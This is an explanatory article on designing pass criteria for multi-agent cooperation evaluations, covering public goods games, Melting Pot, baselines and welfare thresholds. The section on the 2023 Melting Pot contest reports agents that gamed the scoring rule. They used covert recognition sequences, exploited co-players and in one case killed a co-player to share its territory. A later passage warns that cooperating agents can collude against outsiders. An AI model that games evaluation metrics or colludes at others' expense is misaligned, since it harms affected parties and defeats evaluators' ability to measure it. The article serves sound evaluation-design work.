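# Pass criteria for multi-agent cooperation evaluations: absolute thresholds and comparison with baselines

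## What a cooperation evaluation is and what its pass criterion decides

A cooperation evaluation places an artificial agent among other agents and measures how well they do. The agent may be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) or a large language model that reads a description of the situation and replies with a move. The evaluator then uses a pass criterion, a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough. An absolute criterion compares the results with a number fixed in advance, regardless of what other agents achieve. A relative criterion compares them with what a named reference policy achieves in the same environment.

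Scoring such an agent is less straightforward than scoring an image classifier, which sees the same pictures whatever other classifiers do. An agent's score depends on how all the agents in the game behave, so the same agent can do very well with some partners and very badly with others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models, goes further and says that in such games an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population of agents.

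### Social dilemmas

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action available to an agent, based on what the agent has observed and done so far. An episode is one run of the environment from start to finish. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Policies and environments usually involve chance, so evaluators average returns over many episodes. Welfare is the combined payoff of all the agents, expressed as a sum or a mean per agent.

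Agents' interests can agree entirely or conflict entirely, as in chess, but most cooperation evaluations study cases in between. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Each car has an incentive to get its own passenger home as fast as possible, but if every car drives that way, the road jams and everyone is late. In a social dilemma like this one, cooperating benefits the group by more than the cooperating agent loses, so all agents are better off if all cooperate. But each agent does better for itself by defecting, also called free riding, whatever the others do.

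Cooperation can also fail because agents doubt what the others will do. In a stag hunt, a hunter does best by joining the hunt if the others join too, so this doubt is the only obstacle. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four different language models into such a game and found no cooperation. When each model could send a one-word message first, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In a social dilemma, this kind of reassurance does not reduce the temptation to defect, because an agent that is certain the others will cooperate still gains by defecting.

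### A public goods game in three settings

The public goods game is the standard small model of a social dilemma with more than two players. Suppose that four players each receive 10 tokens a round. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a common pool and how many to keep. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and shares it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. If player i contributes cᵢ tokens, the payoff for the round is

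payoff of i = 10 − cᵢ + r(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)/4

If each player contributes the same fraction x of their 10 tokens, each gives up 10x and gets back 10rx, so the payoff per player is 10 + 10(r − 1)x. This ranges from 10 when nobody contributes to 10r when everybody contributes everything. When contributions are unequal, the same formula gives the average payoff, with x as the average fraction contributed, so welfare in this game depends only on the total contributed.

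The game is a dilemma when r is between 1 and 4. A player who contributes a token gets back r/4, which is less than the token was worth if r is below 4, and the loss is the same whatever the other three do. The group as a whole gets back r, which is more than the token was worth if r is above 1. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that for any group size, the multiplier must lie between 1 and the number of players. If it is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and if it is above the number of players, the contributor gains too and has no reason to keep the token.

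The game has r = 1.6 in setting A, r = 3 in setting B, and r = 1.2 in setting C. All three settings satisfy the condition, as the second row of the table shows.

| Tokens per round | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier r | 1.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Contributor's own return on one token, r/4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Payoff per head if nobody contributes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Payoff per head if all contribute everything | 16 | 30 | 12 |
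| Payoff of one free rider among three full contributors | 22 | 32.5 | 19 |
| Payoff of one full contributor among three free riders | 4 | 7.5 | 3 |

The gains from cooperation, meaning the difference in welfare between the outcome where everyone defects and the best joint outcome, are 6 tokens per player in A, 20 in B and 2 in C. The temptation to defect is stronger where these gains are smaller. For each token contributed, a player loses 0.25 tokens in B and 0.70 in C. In C, three players who contribute everything alongside one free rider end up with 9 tokens each, which is less than if nobody had contributed.

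Researchers now run very similar games with language models. Madmoun and Lahlou used four players and the multiplier of setting A, with 20 tokens a round and a phase in which players could spend tokens to punish one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used the same multiplier and number of tokens, and gave the members of a sanctioning group another 20 for rewards and punishments. Each member of that group gets 40 tokens if everyone free rides and 52 if everyone cooperates fully. Other games have more players, which changes the incentive even when the multiplier matches one of these settings. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents play with a multiplier of 3, as in setting B, but each contributed token returns only 0.3 to its owner, as in setting C. The ten-agent game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has a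 multiplier of 5, so each contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group as a whole.

Whether the players meet once or many times also matters. In a single round, defecting is the better choice for any player who cares only about tokens, and the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in one-shot dilemmas almost always defected. GPT-4o, an older model, free-rode in about 80% of its public goods decisions but cooperated about half the time in the other games. Over many rounds, a player can respond to what the others did before. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if another round is likely enough to follow, even purely selfish players can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own policy. Universal defection remains an equilibrium. Both outcomes are therefore possible in a repeated game, and a test can show which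 one a given set of agents reaches. In settings A, B and C, the same four players meet for many rounds, and each starts every round with a fresh 10 tokens.

### The Melting Pot protocol

The evaluator still has to decide which agents fill the four seats. The best-known approach comes from Melting Pot, a suite of test environments from the AI company DeepMind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each test scenario from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the environment itself, made up of the map, the objects on it and the rules for movement and rewards. The background population is a set of agents that the evaluators have prepared beforehand. The agents under test are called focal agents, and the members of the background population are their co-players.

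One of the substrates, Clean Up, is a public goods problem. Players earn reward by harvesting berries, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Somebody has to leave the berries to clean the river, which benefits everyone but earns the cleaner no direct reward. Developers may train their agents on this substrate for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the test co-players in training. Agents trained together adapt to one another's habits, so they can cooperate well with each other but do badly with unfamiliar agents. For the test, the evaluators put focal agents in some of the seats and co-players in the rest, and permit no further training. The suite's primary measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the sum of the focal agents' returns divided by the number of focal agents.

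The ratio of focal agents to co-players varies from scenario to scenario because a developer may not know how common its agents will be once deployed. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that cannot know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber co-players, and the scenario usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar individuals. In visitor mode, co-players are the majority, and the scenario typically tests whether a newcomer can pick up the prevailing conventions. A third mode, universalisation, has no co-players. Copies of a single focal policy fill every seat, which shows what would happen if everyone followed that policy.

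In the public goods game, a group of three focal agents and one co-player is a resident scenario. Suppose that in setting A the focal agents contribute everything and the co-player contributes nothing. The focal per-capita return is then 12 tokens a round. This excludes the co-player's 22 tokens, which count only toward the average welfare of all four players, 14.5 tokens a round.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the protocol to language models, using text environments in which merchants haggle over prices or workers decide whether to strike. The co-players follow recognisable human patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional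 cooperation. Several entrants in the contest that Smith and colleagues describe reported much higher scores on the scenarios available during development than on the held-out ones. The organisers see this as a possible sign of overfitting, which held-out co-players are meant to expose.

### Baselines and co-players

Evaluators often use scripted policies, which are hand-written rules with no learning, in two roles that are easy to confuse. A co-player plays alongside the focal agents, while a baseline replaces them in a separate run so that the evaluator can compare the two results.

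Melting Pot has examples of both a co-player and a baseline. For Clean Up, Agapiou and colleagues made a co-player bot that cleans the river only if others are cleaning. They built it by training a few simple behaviours and chaining them together with hand-written rules. As a baseline, they ran an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random in the focal seats, and used its score as a rough lower reference point when normalising the scores.

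The same script can serve as both co-player and baseline. Tit-for-tat, the classic policy for two players, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A four-player version, here called a matcher, contributes 10 tokens in the first round and then the average of what the other three contributed in the previous round (fractions allowed). Suppose the co-players in setting A are three matchers and the focal agent never contributes. The focal agent earns 22 tokens in the first round and 18 in the second. The matchers cut their contributions by a third every round, so its payoff falls towards 10 and averages about 13.5 over ten rounds. If a fourth matcher replaces the focal agent as the baseline, all four contribute everything and the baseline earns 16 tokens in every round.

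If the evaluator replaces the baseline with random play, the baseline score of 16 changes but the focal agent's score of 13.5 does not. Replacing the co-players changes the test itself. With three co-players who contribute everything unconditionally, the agent that never contributes earns 22 in every round, while a matcher in the same seat still earns 16. A report that an agent "was tested against tit-for-tat" is therefore ambiguous, because tit-for-tat could be the baseline or the co-players' strategy, and the two can give opposite results.

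### Two kinds of criterion and the decisions they serve

An absolute criterion for setting A might require welfare of at least 14 tokens per player, which the players reach when they contribute two thirds of their tokens on average. A relative criterion might require more welfare than four random players achieve. Random players, who choose each contribution from 0 to 10 with equal probability, contribute half their tokens on average and so earn 13 each. A group of agents that earns 13.5 per player therefore fails the absolute criterion but passes the relative one. Under either criterion, the evaluator still has to state which kinds of players the agents played with, because the meaning of a 14-token threshold depends on whether those players were matchers or free riders.

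Absolute thresholds and comparisons with baselines are both common. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning, lets an environment's creator record an absolute reward threshold. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Register and Make* defines this threshold as the reward at which an agent counts as having learnt the environment. Smith and colleagues instead compared the agents in their contest with a baseline they call the rational agent. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

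The criterion also has to suit the decision it is used to make. A software test checks whether a change to the code has broken something. Ray's *RLlib Hard Learning Test* (2022), a set of tests for a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, attaches pass criteria to every test to prevent performance from falling between versions of the code. Such a test runs unattended and has to give a yes or no result, and a programmer loses an afternoon if the result is a wrong "no".

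A benchmark claim is that one way of training agents produces better cooperators than another. Testing it requires comparing the methods on equal terms, but may not require a pass mark. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) simply ranked its entries by average per-capita return.

To decide whether to release an agent, the evaluator has to judge whether it is fit to act among people, or other companies' agents, who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. A high ranking is not enough, because the top agent may still be a free rider if all the agents tested cooperate poorly. Leibo and colleagues use the focal per-capita return only to compare algorithms, and advise anyone planning a practical application to also check whether the co-players do worse when the focal agents join them.

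Developers who track versions ask the narrowest question, which is whether the new agent cooperates less than the old one. The natural baseline for them is the previous version, playing in the same seats with the same co-players. In setting A, a new version that lowers welfare from 15.5 to 14.5 tokens per player still meets a threshold of 14 and beats random play, even though it has lost a sixth of the gains from cooperation.

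## Choosing which outcome the criterion judges

An agent that never contributes can pass the 14-token threshold in setting A, because welfare averages 14.5 tokens per player if its three co-players contribute everything. Raising the threshold to 15 would fail this agent, but it would also fail three focal agents who contribute everything alongside one free-riding co-player, because welfare is again 14.5. A relative criterion based on the agent's own return does worse. The free rider passes it easily, earning 22 tokens where a matcher in its seat would earn 16. The evaluator therefore has to choose which outcome to judge before setting the pass mark.

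The table compares the main candidates over one round of setting A. An equality of 1, the maximum, means that all four players earn the same.

| Who plays | Focal per-capita return | Co-players' per-capita return | Welfare per player | Equality | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One focal contributor, three contributing co-players | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 100% |
| One focal free rider, three contributing co-players | 22 | 12 | 14.5 | 0.87 | 75% |
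| Three focal contributors, one free-riding co-player | 12 | 22 | 14.5 | 0.87 | 75% |
| One focal contributor, three free-riding co-players | 4 | 14 | 11.5 | 0.84 | 25% |
| One focal free rider, three free-riding co-players | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% |

### Returns and total welfare

Focal per-capita return measures how well the agents under test do for themselves. They can raise it by helping the group or by exploiting their co-players, and in the table exploitation raises it most. Agapiou and colleagues nevertheless made it the primary measure in Melting Pot because they wanted one measure that works across the whole suite. The obvious alternative, the total return of all players, can't distinguish good agents from bad ones in a zero-sum game, because it is always zero.

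For practical applications, the evaluator also needs the co-players' per-capita return, which falls if the focal agents harm them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also checking how equally the co-players share any benefit or harm.

However, the co-players' return is a poor measure by itself. Its highest value in the table is 22, where the co-player exploits three focal agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists several practice scenarios with exploitative co-players, including free riders in Clean Up and unconditional defectors in a prisoner's dilemma. A high co-player return in these scenarios can mean that the focal agents let themselves be exploited.

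Total welfare includes every player's payoff but does not show how the payoffs are distributed. Suppose that in setting A two players contribute all 10 of their tokens and two contribute nothing. The contributors earn 8 tokens each and the free riders 18 each, for a total of 52. The total would also be 52 if all four players contributed 5 tokens, but each would earn 13. The two contributors in the first case would have earned more if nobody had contributed, since each would have kept 10 tokens.

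### Equality and sustainability

Researchers usually measure equality with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) defines it for N agents with returns R₁, R₂ and so on as

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all returns)

The payoffs 8, 8, 18 and 18 give an equality of 0.81. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) replaces N with N − 1, which gives 0.74 for the same payoffs. If one of four players takes everything, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 0. An equality threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states the formula. Neither formula works in a zero-sum game, because the returns in the denominator add to zero.

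Equality also doesn't measure how much there is to share, so four free riders are as equal as four full contributors. *The Big Tradeoff averted* (2025) describes the same problem with a shared natural resource, which two selfish players can destroy in equal measure.

Some measures combine the amount earned with its distribution. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, so for a given total it is highest when everyone earns the same. For the payoffs 8, 8, 18 and 18 it is 12, compared with 13 when all four players earn 13. Rawlsian welfare, which is the worst-off player's payoff, falls further, from 13 to 8. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the total return, the lowest agent's return and Nash welfare, after averaging each agent's return over many episodes. The averaging matters because, if the two pairs of players in setting A take turns at contributing, payoffs are unequal in every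 round but each player averages 13 tokens over the whole run.

Sustainability matters when agents share a resource they can use up, such as a fish stock. The 2017 paper measures it as the average time at which agents collect their rewards, because a group that strips the resource early has little to collect later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) measures how long the resource lasts and what share of runs reach the twelfth and last period, but a group that harvests nothing would score perfectly on both.

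Efficiency, which compares the harvest with the largest sustainable one, corrects for this but can give the same score to a group that preserves the resource and one that destroys it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the largest sustainable harvest is 720 units over twelve rounds. A group that harvests 120 units has an efficiency of one sixth, whether it takes 10 units every round or takes all 120 at once and destroys the resource. Measuring survival as well as efficiency distinguishes the two groups. Neither measure is necessary in settings A, B and C, because the players get fresh tokens every round and have nothing to deplete.

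### Cooperative actions and cooperative outcomes

A criterion can count cooperative actions, which seems more direct than measuring welfare. For example, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) counts how many cells of waste the agents clear from the river in Clean Up. In the public goods game, the share of tokens contributed gives the same information as welfare, but in other games more cooperative actions can leave everyone worse off.

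*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in a game of this kind. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. When that probability is 10%, six players who each pay their fair share of 20 keep 20 units, but they would keep 36 on average if nobody paid. A perfect record of cooperation therefore leaves each player 16 units worse off, on average, than if nobody had paid.

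Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not benefit them. Several models correctly identified the strategy with the higher average payoff but barely changed their contributions. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, so the wording of the task explains part of the result. A model can therefore contribute at a high rate out of habit, regardless of what its contributions achieve.

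Agents can also be willing to help but bad at the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a language model worked in an environment where each needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% of requests, but completed only 5.8% as many tasks as a scripted group that played perfectly. They submitted 11% of the tasks for which they already had all the information.

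OpenAI's o3 group reached only 16.9% of the scripted group's output, for a different reason. When the environment answered every request automatically, the o3 group rose to 94.9%, while the GPT-4.1-mini group reached only 14.4%. So the o3 agents could do the work but did not get enough help from one another. An evaluator who saw only the low output of both groups might try to teach o3 to complete tasks, which it could already do.

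A team can also do well with very little cooperation. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired trained agents with people in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup for a shared reward. They used one kitchen where neither cook can make a soup alone and another where either can, although working together is faster. They counted constructive interdependencies, their term for pairs of actions in which one cook makes the other's next step possible, such as putting an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. The pair counts only if the onion ends up in a delivered soup instead of going back and forth.

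Teams with an agent called COLE earned an average reward of 76.2 with only 1.9 constructive interdependencies in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and 56.9 with 11.4 in the kitchen that required it. The two rewards are hard to compare because the kitchens differ, but the first shows that a team can earn a good reward while its members mostly work separately.

This does not hurt the team if both cooks work alone, but it does if one relies on the other. In the optional kitchen, the four types of agent did not respond to between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that only put onions on the counter and left the rest to its partner. Two of the four types earned no reward with it. The average reward with human partners may not reveal this weakness, because a person can make up for an unhelpful agent by doing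 more of the work.

### The Melting Pot contest

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 shows what can happen when a criterion judges only the focal agents' return. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe its design and results. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. They chose four substrates:

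- Clean Up, with seven players.
- Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, in which eight players collect resources that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they meet.
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players plant berries and face competing conventions about which colour to plant.
- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls as territory and can break through them and eliminate one another.

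Teams practised on 22 public scenarios. The final evaluation used 51 held-out scenarios with co-players that the teams could not inspect. However, for ten days before the final evaluation, teams received scores on 12 of those scenarios and could adjust their agents. Each of the 23 teams in the final chose up to three submissions, and its best one counted. The organisers ran each submission for 80 episodes per scenario, except for eight weaker submissions, which they ran for 20.

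The criterion was relative. The organisers averaged the focal per-capita returns and rescaled them so that a score above 1.0 meant beating the best published baseline. Eight of the 23 teams beat it. The ranking was unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes.

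The organisers then examined how the top 12 submissions had earned their returns. The winner used no learning, and its developers instead wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them by watching how they performed. When focal returns were high, co-players' returns were often poor, especially in submissions that relied on hand-written rules. Videos showed focal agents cooperating with each other at the co-players' expense. In one case, two focal agents killed the only co-player and then shared the territory.

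Focal agents have to recognise one another before they can favour their own side. According to the appendix, the winning agents began Territory: Rooms with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of the beam that players use to claim walls. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a co-player, and tried to shoot co-players who came within reach. The appendix also describes a milder case in Clean Up, where the co-players would clean the river if a focal agent started to. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the co-players to start cleaning, and then left to eat.

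Some co-players in the contest were aggressors or defectors, and an agent that defends itself against them will lower their return. A low co-player return therefore does not always show antisocial behaviour. But killing a co-player and sharing its territory clearly falls outside the organisers' own definition of cooperative intelligence, and it still received full credit under the scoring rule. Replacing the comparison with a fixed minimum for focal return would not have solved this problem.

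Trivedi and colleagues had expected that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and co-players, but they had not allowed for people writing rules to do so. They concluded that ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped teams from winning through high scores on a few substrates, as the top two had done. They also thought that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour than using focal return alone.

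### What the contest scores measured

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities contributed to the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that were associated with lower scores, as one would expect if they made a scenario harder. For each submission, they estimated the probability that it could meet each demand and a base chance of success when the demand was absent. Their model multiplies these probabilities, so an agent cannot make up for lacking one ability by having more of another.

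Some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team's main entry had an estimated reciprocity of 0.42, while an entry from a lower-ranked team reached 0.82. The winning entry was better at fitting in as a visitor, at 0.97 against 0.51. Higher-scoring entries also tended to have a higher base chance, meaning they did well in scenarios that made no prosocial demands. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in those scenarios.

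These profiles measure cooperative abilities only indirectly. The reciprocity estimate comes from focal returns in scenarios labelled as requiring reciprocity, not from records of whether an agent returned a favour, so an agent that exploited reciprocating co-players could get a high estimate. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so their estimates are uncertain. The reanalysis is good evidence that the overall score mixed cooperation with other skills, but weaker evidence about which agents cooperated best.

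### Making individual return a measure of mutual gain

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest had chosen scenarios in which an agent could do well while promoting welfare. The Concordia contest for language models, which Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025, set the stricter condition that an agent should do well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. In the haggling scenarios, for instance, the payoffs encourage merchants to reach deals that benefit both sides. If a scenario meets this condition, the evaluator can measure cooperation by an agent's own return.

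In setting A of the public goods game, a matcher earns more than a free rider when the other three players are matchers, but less when the other three contribute unconditionally. A player's own return is therefore a reasonable measure of cooperation only when the other players are matchers.

Smith and colleagues tested agents from 25 teams, all running on the same language model, Gemma 2. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Demands for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the scores depended on social skills. In the Melting Pot contest, by contrast, only seven of the thirteen distinct demands were associated with lower scores.

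The condition did not hold everywhere. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative co-players by design, and agents had short-term reasons to defect. Smith and colleagues say, however, that defecting typically lowered an agent's own return in the end. Evaluators who want to rely on the condition can check it by running a free rider and a cooperator through each scenario and comparing their returns.

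### Choosing a primary quantity and its guards

The 2017 paper on shared resources argues that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have mixed incentives, and several later papers repeat the point. But a pass criterion has to end in a yes or a no, and a long list of measures makes it easy to pick the flattering one afterwards. A workable compromise is to judge one primary quantity and add one or two guards, meaning further quantities that must not fall below a set minimum. The evaluator can choose them as follows:

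1. Decide whose outcome matters for the decision. For a release, this normally includes the co-players, which favours total welfare. For comparing algorithms across a suite that contains zero-sum games, focal return may be the only practical choice.
2. Work out the primary quantity for a few simple policies, including a full cooperator and a free rider, with each set of co-players. If the free rider does as well as the cooperator, or still clears the bar, change the quantity or the co-players, or add a guard.
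3. Give each guard its own minimum and require the agent to meet all of them. In a weighted average, a large enough gain for the focal agents could make up for any amount of harm to others.
4. Fix all of this before running the test. Report contribution rates and similar counts as well, to help explain a failure, but leave them out of the verdict.

In the public goods game, welfare per player is a sensible primary quantity. The first guard requires the co-players to earn at least as much as they would with matchers in the focal seats, apart from a small allowance for chance. The free rider that passes the 14-token threshold fails this guard because its co-players earn 12 tokens instead of 16. The second guard requires the focal agents to earn at least 10 tokens, which is what they would get if nobody contributed. It catches agents that let others exploit them. Three contributors with one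 free-riding co-player earn 12 tokens each in setting A and pass this guard, but in setting C they earn 9 and fail.

The first guard uses matchers because they cut their contributions when a co-player free rides, so an agent that does the same passes. If the evaluator used unconditional contributors instead, an agent would fail for refusing to subsidise a free rider. In a zero-sum game the evaluator should drop this guard, because any agent that plays better than the baseline must leave its opponents with less.

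Neither guard protects people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between some agents can be collusion that harms everyone else. Merchants who agree to keep prices high, for example, can raise both the focal return and the co-players' return while their customers pay more. If the agents' decisions affect outsiders, the environment has to record the outsiders' outcome so that the evaluator can use it as a guard.

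## Setting an absolute bound on welfare

Once the evaluator has chosen welfare per player as the primary quantity, an absolute criterion needs a threshold, T, for it to reach. A sensible T lies between W_N, the welfare when everyone defects or when the players are in an equilibrium of the game, and W*, the best welfare that any combination of policies can achieve. The evaluator can work out both values beforehand.

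### Three ways to write the bar

In the public goods game, W_N is the 10 tokens each player keeps if nobody contributes, and W* is the payoff if everyone contributes fully, which is 16 in A, 30 in B and 12 in C.

The simplest pass criterion is a raw number, such as the 14-token threshold for setting A. This works well if the payoff has a natural unit, such as the food a person needs. However, a reader can't tell how demanding the number is without knowing W_N and W*, and the same number may make no sense in another environment.

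The bar can also be a share of the optimum, T = W*/k. With k = 1.25, the group must reach four fifths of the best possible welfare, which is 12.8 tokens in A. This formula doesn't include W_N, so the bar can fall below it. With k = 2, the bar in A is 8 tokens, so four players who never contribute pass with 10.

Measuring upwards from W_N avoids this problem:

T = W_N + f(W* − W_N)

Here f is the required share of the gains from cooperation. At f = 0 a group of defectors passes, and at f = 1 only a group that reaches the optimum does. With f = 0.6, the threshold in A is 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 13.6 tokens.

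| Tokens per player | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects, W_N | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best joint outcome, W* | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| Bar at k = 1.25 | 12.8 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Bar at f = 0.6 | 13.6 | 22 | 11.2 |
| Ratio W*/W_N | 1.6 | 3 | 1.2 |

In this game, welfare rises in proportion to contributions, so f is also the average share of tokens that the players must contribute. The thresholds of 13.6, 22 and 11.2 therefore all correspond to contributing 60% of tokens. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, at least three of the four must contribute, since two would reach only 50%. For such players, any f above 0.5 and up to 0.75, including 0.6 and 0.7, gives the same verdicts.

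The evaluator has to calculate W_N and W* for the actual players. Suppose three of the players in setting A are co-players who never contribute. The single focal agent can raise welfare from 10 to at most 11.5, so no agent can reach the bar of 13.6. Replacing W* with 11.5 lowers the bar to 10.9, which the agent can reach by contributing 6 tokens. But it then earns only 6.4 tokens and fails the guard that requires focal agents to earn at least 10. A welfare bar is unsuitable for this scenario because the agent can reach it only by letting the others exploit it.

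### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much welfare a group can lose through self-interest. It is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In a single round of the public goods game, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, so the price of anarchy is 1.6 in A, 3 in B and 1.2 in C. Playing many rounds adds equilibria, but none that are worse. A player who keeps every token is sure of at least 10 a round, so no equilibrium can give anyone less than that on average.

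A bar of the form W*/k exceeds W_N only if k is smaller than the price of anarchy. In setting C, k is 1.25 and the price of anarchy is 1.2, so the bar of 9.6 falls below what free riders earn.

However, the price of anarchy changes if every player receives an extra payment unrelated to cooperation. With 10 more tokens each, the two outcomes in setting A become 20 and 26, and the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.3 although the incentives are the same. The extra 20 tokens for sanctions in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used have the same effect, making the ratio 52/40, or 1.3. The formula with f avoids this problem because adding 10 tokens to every payoff also raises the bar by 10, from 13.6 to 23.6, so the same groups pass.

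Setting a bound is also difficult because a game may have many equilibria, and theory alone does not predict which one the players will reach. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) studies one such game, the Bargaining Table. Two players each say, without communicating, who should get each of several disks. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any complete agreement is an equilibrium, including one that gives every disk to the same player.

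Suppose the disks are worth 100 points in total. The players' total is 100 in every equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1 and the formula gives a bar of 100 whatever f is. The evaluator could instead define W_N as the total when both players claim every disk, which is −40. With f = 0.6, the bar is then −40 + 0.6 × 140 = 44 points. This bar is more useful if the test is about avoiding costly disagreements. Because the bar depends on W_N, a report should say how the evaluator chose it.

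Equilibrium welfare can also depend on how patient the players are. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four electricity users who share a battery-like reserve that refills fastest when half full. They approximated how self-interested users would behave in equilibrium. When energy was scarcest, users who valued each round 5% less than the one before preserved the reserve, while those who valued it 10% less drained the reserve to 58% below the half-full level on average. An evaluator who took W_N from this calculation would first have to decide how patient selfish users are. The everyone-defects outcome doesn't require that assumption, so it is the better default where it is clear what defecting means.

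### What a fixed bound offers

A fixed bound keeps its meaning when other agents change. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used such reference scores in a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, published in 1980. The usual payoffs, also used in *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), give each player 3 points per move when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. Over one of Axelrod's 200-move matches, each player therefore scores 600 if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect. A program's rank depends on which other programs enter, but 600 points for both players means full cooperation in any tournament with these payoffs and this match length.

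With f = 0.6, the average score in a match must reach 440 points, which is too low a threshold to rule out exploitation. A player who defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 points per move while the cooperator earns nothing. They finish with 1,000 and 0 points, and their average of 500 passes. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to set f above 0.75 or also set a minimum for the lower score.

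A fixed bound can also stand for a real harm, such as the loss of a resource that people depend on. The fishery in GovSim, the test environment that *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced in 2024, is a simple example. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses permanently. The group can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely.

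GPT-4o performed best of the fifteen language models in the 2024 tests, but it kept the resource alive for all twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. It would have passed any comparison with the other models but failed a requirement that the resource survive in nine runs out of ten. If the harm is serious, the absolute requirement is the better guide, because a model can outperform the others and still often let the resource collapse.

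More recent models have also lost the fishery in many runs. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and permanently drops out if its catch and savings fall short. With plentiful fish, 29 of 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent left, and in 21 of those no agent starved. When the agents could write and vote on binding laws, the number of runs without starvation rose to 30, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because the rules changed, these results can't be compared directly with those from 2024.

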